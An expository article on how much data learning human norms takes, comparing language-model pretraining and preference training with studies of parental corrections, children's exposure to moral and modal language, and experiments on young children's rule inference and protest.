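# How much data learning human norms takes, and what that implies for AI alignment

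## What counts as learning a norm, and how to count the data

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. One branch, value learning, studies how machines can infer what people want or approve of from examples, corrections, comparisons or stated principles. A young child can pick up the rule of a game from a few demonstrations, sometimes from one. By comparison, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process trillions of words before their developers adjust them with thousands to millions of human judgments.

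Those figures count different things, so they can't be compared directly. A model uses most of its text to learn what shoes, promises and kitchens are, while a child who learns a game from one demonstration already knows about pieces, turns and other people. Taken at face value, the figures put children ahead by many orders of magnitude and suggest that machines would learn values from far less data if engineers could give them whatever children start with. A fair comparison requires deciding what counts as having learned a norm and which unit to use for the data.

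### Norms and their kinds

A norm is a shared standard for how people in some group ought to act. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) begins by setting aside the word's statistical sense. If most people in a town go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, that is "the norm" there, but it isn't wrong to stay home. A norm in our sense sets a standard of correctness and gives people a reason to act. It applies to anyone in the relevant circumstances, but only in certain contexts. For example, using one's hands is right in handball and wrong in soccer. A household where everyone happens to go barefoot has a habit, which becomes the norm "no shoes indoors" once its members believe that a guest in boots is doing something wrong.

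Psychologists distinguish moral, conventional and prudential norms. A moral norm concerns harm, justice or rights, like the rule against hitting another child. A conventional norm keeps social life orderly in a particular place and could have been different, like the rule against wearing pajamas to school. A prudential norm mainly protects the person who obeys it, like the rule against touching a hot stove. The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test to distinguish moral from conventional norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. An experimenter asks a child whether an act would still be wrong if the principal allowed it, or at another school, or at another time. Most children give different answers for hitting and for wearing pajamas by their fourth birthday.

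Researchers dispute how far the line between moral and conventional norms extends beyond such textbook cases. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral. "No shoes indoors" looks conventional because the householder can waive it and the neighbors may not have the rule, but a family could well feel more strongly about shoes in a room where it prays. The kind of norm affects how much data a learner needs, because learners generalize more widely from rules they think are moral. After one example, they will apply such a rule in the next town, whereas if they think it is conventional, they have to check what people do there.

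### How a language model gets its data

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions.

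Post-training is the stage after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect thousands of preference comparisons, which are judgments about which of two outputs is better, and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores new outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A reward model applies what it learned from a limited number of human judgments to millions of outputs that no person reads, so any mistakes in what it learned also carry over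 to those outputs.

The second stage can need far less data than the first. Zhou and colleagues (2023) needed only 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well, a result cited in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

### Three things the data has to do

The request "shoes off, please" teaches different things to different listeners. A one-year-old may learn that the things on her feet are called shoes. A visitor from abroad, who already knows what shoes are, learns that this household forbids them indoors. The family's ten-year-old son knows the rule but has walked in with muddy boots anyway, so for him the request is one more push to follow it.

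A learner needs data to acquire the concepts a norm uses, to learn that the norm applies in a given setting, and to make its behavior follow the norm. The question "how much data does learning a norm take?" could refer to any of these three, and the answers can differ by a factor of millions.

To represent the shoe rule at all, a learner needs the concepts "shoe", "indoors" and "guest", and the idea that somebody ought to do something. Most of the data that supplies these has nothing to do with norms. Children get it from ordinary life and language models get it from pretraining. Comparing a model's whole pretraining text with the single demonstration a child sees of a game counts the data behind the model's concepts but omits the data behind the child's.

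Knowing the concepts is not enough to know which norms hold where. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), language models estimated how acceptable people find everyday behavior more accurately than nearly all of the individual people who judged the same scenarios. Models were less accurate about how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations each. The models estimated the spread between societies at 43 to 49 percent of its measured size. For the average scenario, their ranking of societies correlated with the measured ranking at only 0.23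 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. The models may be applying the norms they know best to every society, but Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack local knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out. Asking in the local language helped modestly, which suggests that the models had at least some of this knowledge. Post-training does not automatically fill the gap either. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the limits of training on human comparisons.

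Once a person adopts a norm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, it guides their actions and gives them a standard for judging actions. Children can judge by a norm for years before they consistently act on it. In *I Should but I Won’t*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. They asked some how many they should share with another child and let others share. The three- and four-year-olds who were asked said they should give 1.76 stickers on average, close to an even split, while those allowed to share gave 0.50. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, the figures were 2.00 and 1.71.

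The younger children already knew the norm. They also did not plan to share fairly and then fail to follow through, since another group of the same age predicted giving only 0.94. Scores on two tests of self-control did not explain why sharing increased with age, and Smith and colleagues conclude that children come to give the norm more weight when following it means giving something up. A later study, *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, again considers behavioral control as a possible cause, so the reason for the gap remains unsettled. Under either explanation, telling a four-year-old the rule again would be the wrong kind of data.

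This last quantity is hard to measure because someone can act in line with a rule without following it. A toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward has made a legal chess move without following any rule of chess. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that watching the moves alone will not reveal the difference, and they give more weight to what a child does when somebody else breaks the rule. Similarly, a language model whose answers comply with a norm in every test so far may not be following that norm.

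The three demands are distinguished by what a piece of data does for a given learner, so they do not line up neatly with the stages of training. Pretraining text contains many explicitly stated norms, and post-training can teach a new one.

### Words, corrections, comparisons and bits

Researchers who study children at home count words or corrections, while engineers count tokens or comparisons. These units can't be converted into one another. A word count measures exposure regardless of topic, so a child could hear a million words without hearing any about shoes. A correction is a parent's reaction to a particular act. The child hears the parent's tone of voice and sees the muddy floor, but still has to work out which feature of the act was the problem. A preference comparison ranks two outputs. It provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question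 when both answers are equally likely, and it doesn't show whether either output was acceptable.

The same dataset can look large or small depending on the unit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, uses example conversations totaling 9.01 million samples, 66.7 million turns or 44.5 billion tokens. Only 27.0 billion of those tokens directly shape the weights, because training masks out the rest, such as the user's side of each conversation.

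Bits seem like the natural common unit, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues use them to measure how much more information a pretrained model needs to do a task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how long that program must be if it can use the model's weights. The exact length can't be computed, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. Programs as short as 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes, about the size of an ordinary image file) were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

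This supports the view that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly brings them out. However, the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result applies to norms only by analogy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure only the finished program, not the procedure that found it. A short program may take a great deal of data to find, just as a four-digit code may take many guesses.

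### Sample complexity and the value of a bias

Learning theory gives an exact answer for simple cases. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive it for a learner that has a finite set H of candidate rules and picks any rule that fits all its examples. Write |H| for the number of candidates, ε for the error rate the learner may have on future cases, and δ for the chance of failure it may run. Then m examples are enough if

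m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

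Suppose a house has four rooms and five kinds of people who might walk through them: parent, child, grandparent, guest and repairer. That makes 20 situations. A shoe rule marks each one as allowed or forbidden, so there are 2^20 possible rules, a little over a million. If we want the learner to be wrong in at most one case in ten (ε = 0.1), and to reach that accuracy 95 times in 100 (δ = 0.05), the bound is 10 × (13.86 + 3.00), or 169 examples. A learner that assumes only the room matters has 2^4 = 16 candidate rules and needs 10 × (2.77 + 3.00), or 58 examples.

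That assumption about rooms is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit its data. A bias can favor some rules without ruling out the others. For example, the learner could give most of its initial belief to the 16 room-only rules and spread the small remainder over the million others. An inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before the learner sees the data is called a prior.

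These numbers are sufficient when examples are drawn at random from any mix of situations, but a helpful teacher who went through the house case by case would need only 20 examples, or four for the room-only learner. The numbers also cover only the data needed to learn which norm holds. The formula assumes that the learner can already tell a guest from a repairer, and it doesn't address whether the learner will follow the norm once it has learned it.

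### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose the household forbids shoes to everyone except repairers, who account for 15 of every 100 cases in each room. No room-only rule can express that, so the bias that reduced the number of examples needed by 111 also excludes the true rule. The best of the 16 candidates forbids shoes everywhere and is wrong 15 percent of the time, above the 10 percent allowed. This part of a learner's error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the approximation error, does not depend on the size of the sample.

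A learner without a bias cannot generalize beyond the situations it has seen. If it treats all 2^20 rules as equally good and has seen ten of the 20 situations, it has no basis for predicting the other ten. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. For any learner that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible cases, there is a task that another learner can solve but on which this one has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error rate of at least one in eight.

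The guarantee also requires that the labels be correct and that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Real learners can count on neither. Learned values are robust if they give the intended verdict in new situations and despite some bad data, and brittle if they do not. An ambulance crew at the door is a new situation. A distracted parent who nods at a guest's boots in the kitchen supplies bad data, and a learner that discards every rule contradicted by an example will then discard the true one. A learner can instead pick the rule with the fewest mistakes, but the guarantee then requires more examples and is only that the learner's error rate will be within ten percentage points of the best candidate's. By a version of the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give for this case, 1,293 examples suffice for the 16 rules and 3,511 for the 2^20.

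The same bias can help with one of these problems and hurt with the other. A forgiving learner that considers only rooms pools everything it has seen in the kitchen, so a single mistaken nod has little effect. A forgiving learner with 2^20 candidates may have seen only one guest in the kitchen, in which case it would copy the mistake. But the room-only learner would also tell an ambulance crew to take off their boots, because it considers only which room they are in.

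## Observations of how much correction and moral talk children receive

To find out how many examples of norms children get, researchers have filmed families at home, asked mothers for daily reports and searched transcripts of family talk.

### Corrections in the second year

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) followed 26 families in the western United States. An observer spent two and a half hours in each home when the child was 14 months old, and returned to most of them at 19 and 24 months. The observer filmed from a distance and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticized what the child had done. Over 72 visits, the observer logged 1,861 of these situations, or 10.3 an hour.

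Only 120 of the situations (6.4 percent) involved harm to others, such as hitting or biting a parent, a sibling or a pet. Another 699 were prudential, like climbing on furniture. The remaining 1,042 were what Dahl calls pragmatic, where the child made a mess or caused some other inconvenience. Dahl left a few other situations out of the analysis, and breaches of convention made up 2 percent of everything logged. The norms that psychologists study most were therefore a small part of what these toddlers were corrected for.

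Mothers were more insistent about harm to others than about prudential matters (dangers to the child) or pragmatic ones. Of their commands about harm, 90 percent were direct, like "Don't hit your brother", compared with 76 percent in prudential situations and 73 percent in pragmatic ones. They relented or compromised in 2.5 percent of harm situations and 10.3 percent of pragmatic ones. The seriousness of the injury does not explain this, because coders rated the dangers to the child as worse, on average, than the harm to others. Dahl suggests that a mother's firmness helps children tell one kind of norm from another. Children obeyed at once more often in harm situations (59 percent, against 42 and 46 percent in the other two), but we can't tell from these observations whether their mothers' firmness was the reason.

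Corrections often leave the child much to work out. In about nine out of ten prudential and pragmatic situations, the mother stepped in before the child had finished the act, so the child had to guess what she was objecting to. Mothers gave an explanation in 41 percent of situations. Of their explanations for why harming someone was wrong, 63 percent mentioned that it hurt. By Dahl's figures, mothers stated a general rule, such as "We don't run in the stairs", in only about one situation in twenty. Some philosophers argue that moral input is too poor to explain what children end up knowing.

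### From an hour to a year

At Dahl's rate of 10.3 corrections an hour, a toddler awake for ten hours a day would get about 38,000 corrections a year. Some 2,400 of them would be about harming others. Mothers explained their corrections about equally often in all three kinds of situation, so the child would hear roughly 600 times a year that hitting or biting hurts somebody.

The units differ, but 38,000 is well within the range for the number of human judgments developers use to adjust a language model. A child who learns a game from one demonstration has already had years of correction about other things.

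The estimate may be too high, because Dahl's visits were probably busier than an average hour. The mother and an older sibling were present at every visit, and siblings were the targets in 43 percent of the harm situations. Dahl also scheduled the visits to include a mealtime, when children can spill food. These choices made the families easier to compare, but they make it risky to extrapolate from the visits to a whole day.

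*Caregivers' everyday moral reasoning predicts young children's aggressive, prosocial, and moral development* (Essler and Paulus, 2022) provides a check on the figure for harm. In the study, 220 German mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months were asked to report every evening, for nine days, how many moral transgressions the child had committed or attempted. On average, the mothers responded on seven days and reported transgressions on four of them, with 2.22 per day on those four. That is about 1.3 a day overall, or 460 a year, a fifth of the number from Dahl's rate. The mothers spent ten waking hours a day with their children, so the assumption about hours doesn't explain the difference. Evening reports probably miss minor incidents, and 43 percent of the mothers had only one child. But the study counted insults and snatched toys as well as blows, and excluded 38 mothers who reported no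 transgressions, both of which raise the average. For harm, a figure between several hundred and 2,400 a year seems reasonable. The study doesn't check the figures for corrections about danger and mess, which are far more numerous.

Children can't safely treat silence as approval either. According to *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions*, a dissertation on the same American families, the children harmed someone without provocation 0.85 times an hour at 14 months, 1.42 times at 19 months and 1.27 times at 24 months. Mothers intervened over harm about 0.67 times an hour. One intervention can cover several harmful acts, which may account for some of the difference, but some acts probably drew no reaction.

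The yearly estimate also covers only how mothers responded when they disapproved of something their child did. It leaves out fathers, praise, stories and other children, as well as what a toddler learns from watching a brother get scolded or from being bitten.

Some corrections may also teach more than others. Five months after the daily reports, Essler and Paulus asked the mothers about their children's behavior. Mothers who had reasoned more with their children reported less aggression and more sharing and comforting, though firm instructions also predicted more sharing. This is weak evidence that reasons teach more than bare commands, since only 72 of the 220 mothers took part again and the same mothers supplied both sets of reports.

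### Moral words in family talk

Transcripts cover more families and a wider range of ages than home visits can. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched about 1.01 million English utterances for some 2,000 moral words. The utterances came from recordings of children aged one to six in CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and their caregivers. The word list came from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five concerns, each with an opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, purity and degradation.

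About 31,000 utterances, or 3 percent, contained at least one of the words. Some of these had nothing to do with morality, as when "fair" meant an event. Ramezani and colleagues therefore had adults judge 1,371 utterances and used those judgments to label the others automatically.

Words for care and harm, such as "help" and "hurt", came first and made up more than 95 percent of one-year-olds' moral language. Words about fairness and cheating came next and passed 10 percent by age six. Religious words like "praying" followed. Words about authority came after that and reached 5 percent by age five, followed by words about loyalty, which never rose above 2 percent. Expressions of moral disgust came last. Caretakers' speech showed a similar order, though caretakers talked more about fairness and children talked more about cheating. Experiments suggest that children become sensitive to care,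 fairness, authority and loyalty in roughly the same order.

This ranking is based on vocabulary, however, and a child can use a moral word without making a moral point. "Help me" can count as care even if the speaker just wants a toy from a high shelf. Parents also exert authority without using any word on the list, as in "Yes, you are going." When Ramezani and colleagues applied their labels to the utterances without listed words, they classified another 200,000 as moral, and fairness and authority made up a larger share of the caretakers' moral talk. They treat this result with caution, because the adult raters had judged only utterances with listed words. Depending on what counts as moral, such talk could be 3 percent of the conversation or more than 20 percent.

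### Training a classifier on children's talk

Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether a simple program trained on this talk could classify moral language written by adults. They represented each word by a word vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors in each utterance and trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to predict the utterance's moral label from that average. They then tested the classifier on tweets, Reddit comments and short statements of everyday norms from the Social-Chem 101 dataset.

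The classifier decided whether a text was about morality and which foundation it expressed. The table gives the proportion of correct answers after training on children's own speech, using word2vec vectors.

| Task and test data | Chance | Vectors trained only on CHILDES | Vectors pretrained on large corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or not: tweets | 0.50 | 0.535 | 0.634 |
| Moral or not: everyday norms | 0.50 | 0.521 | 0.585 |
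| Moral or not: Reddit | 0.50 | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| Which foundation: tweets | 0.10 | 0.131 | 0.301 |
| Which foundation: everyday norms | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.174 |
| Which foundation: Reddit | 0.20 | 0.253 | 0.277 |

Ramezani and colleagues conclude that the moral information in CHILDES is enough by itself to support judgments about new scenarios. The CHILDES-only scores are weak evidence for that. Most are one to four points above chance. The largest margin, on Reddit foundations, disappears when compared with a control classifier trained on randomly labeled utterances, which scored 0.25. With GloVe vectors instead, the CHILDES-only classifier scored below chance (0.486) at identifying moral Reddit comments.

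The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Both classifiers learned about morality from the same labeled utterances and differed only in their word vectors. CHILDES has a small, simple vocabulary, and words that rarely occur there get poor vectors. Vectors from large corpora can place "fraud" close to "cheating", so that what a classifier learns about one carries over to the other. On tweets, better vectors raised the margin over chance from 3.5 points to 13.4 with no additional moral labels.

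Most of the improvement came from data for acquiring concepts. Children get much of that data by seeing and handling things, and transcripts capture none of that experience. The large corpora may be making up for its absence, so the gap doesn't show that children need as much text as the pretrained vectors were trained on.

A classifier of the same kind, trained on tweets with pretrained vectors, scored 0.65 at recognizing moral tweets, barely more than the one trained on children's speech. It scored 0.61 at naming the moral foundation, about twice as high as the one trained on children's speech.

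### "Can" and "have to"

People often state norms without moral vocabulary, by saying what someone can or has to do. Dieuleveut, Cournane and Hacquard (2023), in *Assessing how the linguistic input affects children's mastery of modals*, counted these modal verbs in recordings of 12 mothers playing at home with their two-year-olds. Of the mothers' 305,123 utterances, 5.8 percent contained a modal, with "can" in 3.4 percent and "have to" in about 0.8 percent. Not all of these would have expressed norms, since "can" can also express ability, as in "Can you reach it?"

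"Have to" poses a logical problem for the learner because anything a person has to do is also something they can do. If a girl thinks that "have to" means "can", then "You have to take your shoes off" will sound true to her whenever it is true, so she can't discover her mistake from sentences like this. "You don't have to take your shoes off" could correct her, if she can see that taking them off is allowed. But only 4.5 percent of the mothers' uses of "have to" were negative, around 100 in the collection.

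To see how well the children used these verbs, Dieuleveut and colleagues removed them from the transcripts and asked adults to guess which one the child had said. The adults were right 75 percent of the time for "can" but only 55 percent for "have to", where chance would give 50 percent. In an earlier experiment with adults' speech, they were right about 82 percent of the time for both verbs. Children used "have to" more like adults if their mothers said "don't have to" relatively often and used more modals in general. The frequency of "have to" in the mothers' speech made no detectable difference. This part of the study included only ten children, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that a few revealing examples can help children learn more than many ordinary ones.

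### How many words children hear

Estimates of how many words children hear vary several-fold. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses transcripts from 42 children to estimate that children hear 1,537 words of child-directed speech an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 6.7 million a year. A child one standard deviation below that rate would hear 3.9 million words a year, and a child one standard deviation above it would hear 11.5 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a million words a month as a rough upper limit for American children.

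Daylong recordings show that the amount of adult speech around children varies widely between homes. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of 17,267 adult words a day for 84 two-year-olds, with individual totals ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. The average would be 6.3 million words a year. The recording system counts all adult speech near the child, whether or not it is addressed to the child.

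On these figures, a five-year-old has heard between 10 and 60 million words. A model trained on one trillion words has processed at least 16,000 times as many. Children also receive far more correction relative to the language they hear. Dahl's rate of 10.3 corrections an hour, at 1,537 words an hour, is one correction for every 150 words or so. A model that received a million human judgments after a trillion words of pretraining would have one for every million words.

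### Where adults seldom address small children

The counts of corrections all come from the United States and Germany, and they may not hold elsewhere. Dahl cites an anthropologist's observation that Inuit families rarely corrected very young children explicitly, and similar reports from other communities. Inuit children still grow up to share their community's norms, so learning norms can't require tens of thousands of early corrections.

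Some children also hear little speech of any kind addressed to them. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, cite a comparison in which toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village received 55 utterances an hour and toddlers in Chicago received 605. Their own experiments tested infants in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, who spend most of the day in a sling on their mothers' backs. Adults there seldom speak to infants, and when they do, they often give a brief order such as "don't cry".

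Tseltal adults greet one another with terms that depend on each person's sex and relative age. Nobody greets an infant this way, so infants can learn the terms only by overhearing them. Foushee and Srinivasan sat 21 infants, about 11 months old on average, in front of two screens showing different faces. Each infant's mother closed her eyes and repeated a greeting term that she heard through headphones. The odds that the infant was looking at the matching face rose by about 30 percent after she said it. A second analysis, which could use fewer of the infants, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The infants had apparently begun to learn the words that a norm of respectful greeting depends on. The experiment did not test whether they knew that people ought to greet their elders this way.

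Some studies find smaller differences than others in how much speech children hear across societies. For *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024) transcribed randomly chosen clips from daylong recordings of 69 children under three who were learning North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal or Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. Speech addressed to the child averaged between 3.1 and 4.8 minutes an hour in every group, and the Tseltal and North American averages were both about 3.5. Age may explain part of the disagreement with Foushee and Srinivasan, who tested infants who could not yet walk, because Tseltal adults talk to children more once they can walk. The samples were also small, with ten Tseltal children. Bunce and colleagues also cite estimates as low as half a minute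 an hour for the Tsimane' of Bolivia.

Their random sampling also casts doubt on the higher word counts. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 160 words a minute, the overall average of 3.7 minutes comes to less than 600 words an hour, well under half of 1,537. The children could also hear about ten minutes an hour of speech addressed to adults, and all five groups had more of this than of speech to the child. Any count of corrections would miss what the children learned about norms from listening to it.

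## Experiments on how few examples children need

Psychologists study how many examples a child needs to learn a particular norm by making up games, usually for three-year-olds. Because the game is new to the child, the experimenter knows exactly how many examples she has had. Recordings made at home can't provide this count, because nobody knows what the child had already seen and heard of the norm. The experiments measure only the data needed to learn that a norm holds.

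### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) introduced the method that most of this work uses. In one of its games, an experimenter used a wooden bat to push a block across a Styrofoam board into a gutter, and called this "daxing", an invented word. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated that as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a hand puppet called Max, who had been absent until then, said he was going to dax and tipped the board.

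The researchers filmed the children's reactions and scored an objection as normative protest if it used the language of rules, as in "It does not go like this!", and as imperative protest if it only told Max what to do, as in "Take the stick!" A child who gives an order may simply prefer the other action, so each child also played games in which the experimenter presented both actions as equally good and Max said only that he would show the child something. Max did the same thing in both kinds of game, so children who merely preferred the other action should have objected equally often in both.

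The first study tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, with two games of each kind per child. The three-year-olds used normative language significantly more often when Max had made a mistake. They did so in a little under half of those games, an estimate read from the graph in *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015). The two-year-olds' normative language did not differ reliably between the two kinds of game. When the researchers also counted orders, both age groups objected more when Max had made a mistake.

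In a second study, 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which players used a two-colored block as a die to determine whether they could put another block through a hole in a wall. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children objected far more often if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. A group of 24 two-year-olds, who played a simpler version, showed the same pattern but hardly ever used normative language. So even the two-year-olds did not treat the game's rule as a rule about blocks in general.

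### One demonstration and no instruction

In those games, the experimenter named the correct action and sometimes demonstrated a mistake. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) left out this help. An adult performed an action on unfamiliar objects without naming it or suggesting that there was a right way. The adult then gave the child a turn, saying "Now, you can have that", and afterwards Max did something different. Sixty-four three-year-olds each played four such games.

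Some theorists hold that children treat an action as general knowledge when an adult signals that he is teaching them. To test this, the experiment had the adult sit at the same table as half of the children, use their names and make eye contact. For the other half, he was a stranger at a separate table who never looked at them. The adult also either handled the objects as if he knew them well or seemed puzzled by them and appeared to improvise. The table shows how many children objected to what Max did in at least one of the four games.

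| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Child watched a stranger | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Signals of teaching made no difference to how often children objected, but the adult's apparent familiarity with the objects had a large effect. Children objected in an average of 2.47 of the four games (62 percent) when he seemed to know the objects and 1.13 (28 percent) when he seemed to improvise. The gap remained in games where the child had fully copied the action, with rates of 70 and 42 percent. This comparison matters because children also copied the adult more when he seemed knowledgeable, so they might have objected only because Max was not doing what they had done.

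One demonstration of pushing a block is equally consistent with a rule that players must push it and with no rule at all. The children had not seen Max's alternative before or been told it was wrong, so they must have had an inductive bias toward treating a confident adult's action as the way people do it.

These rates probably overstate how readily children protest. Schmidt and colleagues also counted it as protest when a child pointed to a tool that Max had left out or handed it to him. Before the games, every child had watched Max make obvious blunders, such as drawing with the wrong end of a pencil, and if the child didn't step in, the experimenter asked for help. This warm-up was the same in all conditions, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made all the children readier to correct Max.

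### Rules read into arbitrary acts

About half of the children who watched the adult improvise objected to Max at least once, although they had little reason to think there was a right way to play. In a 2016 experiment described by Schmidt and Rakoczy, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the act and protested when someone else later handled the junk differently. They did not infer a rule if the adult had marked the action as an accident. Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency to see norms everywhere "promiscuous normativity".

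Children even enforce rules they invented themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think of a way to play with a toy, and then a puppet played with it differently. Five-year-olds who had invented their way of playing and played it alone objected about as often as those who had done both with others. Three-year-olds also objected, but less often. Asking for a game with rules rather than just a way to play made no apparent difference.

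Something similar may explain overimitation, the copying of steps that plainly have no effect. If an adult knocks on a toy jewel before putting it back, many children will knock too. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, argue that children often know the step is useless but assume it is part of the activity. Psychologists had first thought that these children misunderstood cause and effect. As evidence for the newer view, Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children leave the step out when the goal is efficiency. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) cite evidence that children protest when other people omit steps the children know to be unnecessary. Children treat these omissions as less serious than real mistakes, though. In an experiment that Brandl and colleagues describe, three- to five-year-olds objected less when a puppet skipped the knock than when it tried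 to polish the jewel with a black marker.

Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that inferring too many rules helps children pick up their culture's enormous number of practices quickly. A child who does this risks little, perhaps an unnecessary knock, but a machine with the same habit could do more damage.

### Limits that children put on a new norm

Children enforce some norms more strictly on their own group. Rakoczy and Schmidt describe a 2012 experiment in which three-year-olds saw members of their own group and of another group do things wrong. The children protested equally against both groups for harming someone without reason and for using an inefficient means to an end, but they criticized their own group significantly more for playing a game incorrectly. The Bayesian models of rule learning address how a learner could work out which group a norm covers.

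By age three, children's protests reflect the same distinction between moral and conventional norms that older children make in interviews. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children didn't protest against someone who had no choice but to do harm, yet many still objected when someone had no choice but to break a rule about sorting objects. It isn't clear whether children think that only conventions are human inventions, or see all norms as inventions but feel more strongly about some of them.

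Children can apply moral norms in the laboratory without a demonstration. In an experiment by Vaish and colleagues, which Brandl and colleagues summarize, more three-year-olds protested when a puppet tore up an absent puppet's drawing than when it tore up a blank sheet, although nobody in the experiment had taught them a rule. But by that age, American and German children have already been corrected many times about harming others, so how quickly they learn a game is little evidence of how much data they needed to learn norms about harm.

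Some of the basis for moral norms may develop even earlier. In several experiments, infants under a year old reached for a character that had helped another rather than one that had hindered it. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results, and Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that an infant can prefer helpers without judging that hindering is wrong.

A single dissenter can weaken a norm that children have only just inferred. In *Is the majority always right?* (Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan, 2023), 180 four- and five-year-olds watched videos of other children dropping balls into colored tubes. When three children all used the same tube, the viewers mostly chose that tube too and protested when a puppet chose another. They did both less often when the video also showed a fourth child using a different tube. The fourth child dropped three balls, so the viewers saw each tube used equally often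 and could not simply copy the more frequent choice.

In another experiment, which Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if all the players had agreed to it, but not if anyone had disagreed, even when 90 percent were in favor. The children who enforced rules they had invented alone did so without any agreement, so agreement can't be what makes a rule count for children. The results fit together if children assume a norm exists until somebody openly departs from it. In that case, a single example can be enough to establish a norm, though one counterexample can seriously weaken it.

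Beliefs that children already hold seem harder to shift. In *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) told 234 American children aged six to nine that various behaviors were common or uncommon. From age six, hearing that a behavior was common influenced children's judgments about how people should act more than hearing that one was uncommon. Hearing how many people shared a personal preference had no such effect. But when the researchers asked for the children's own views before telling them how common a behavior was, the children did not consistently change their minds.

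### What a protest shows

A child who objects to Max may think he has broken a rule or may just have expected him to do something else. Brandl and colleagues propose three ways to explain the protests without assuming that children grasp a norm. Children might be siding with the adult who introduced the game, trying to help a puppet who seems unable to play, or reacting to the mismatch between what Max says and what he does. The third explanation is a problem for both 2008 studies, because Max said he would dax and then did something else only when his action was a mistake.

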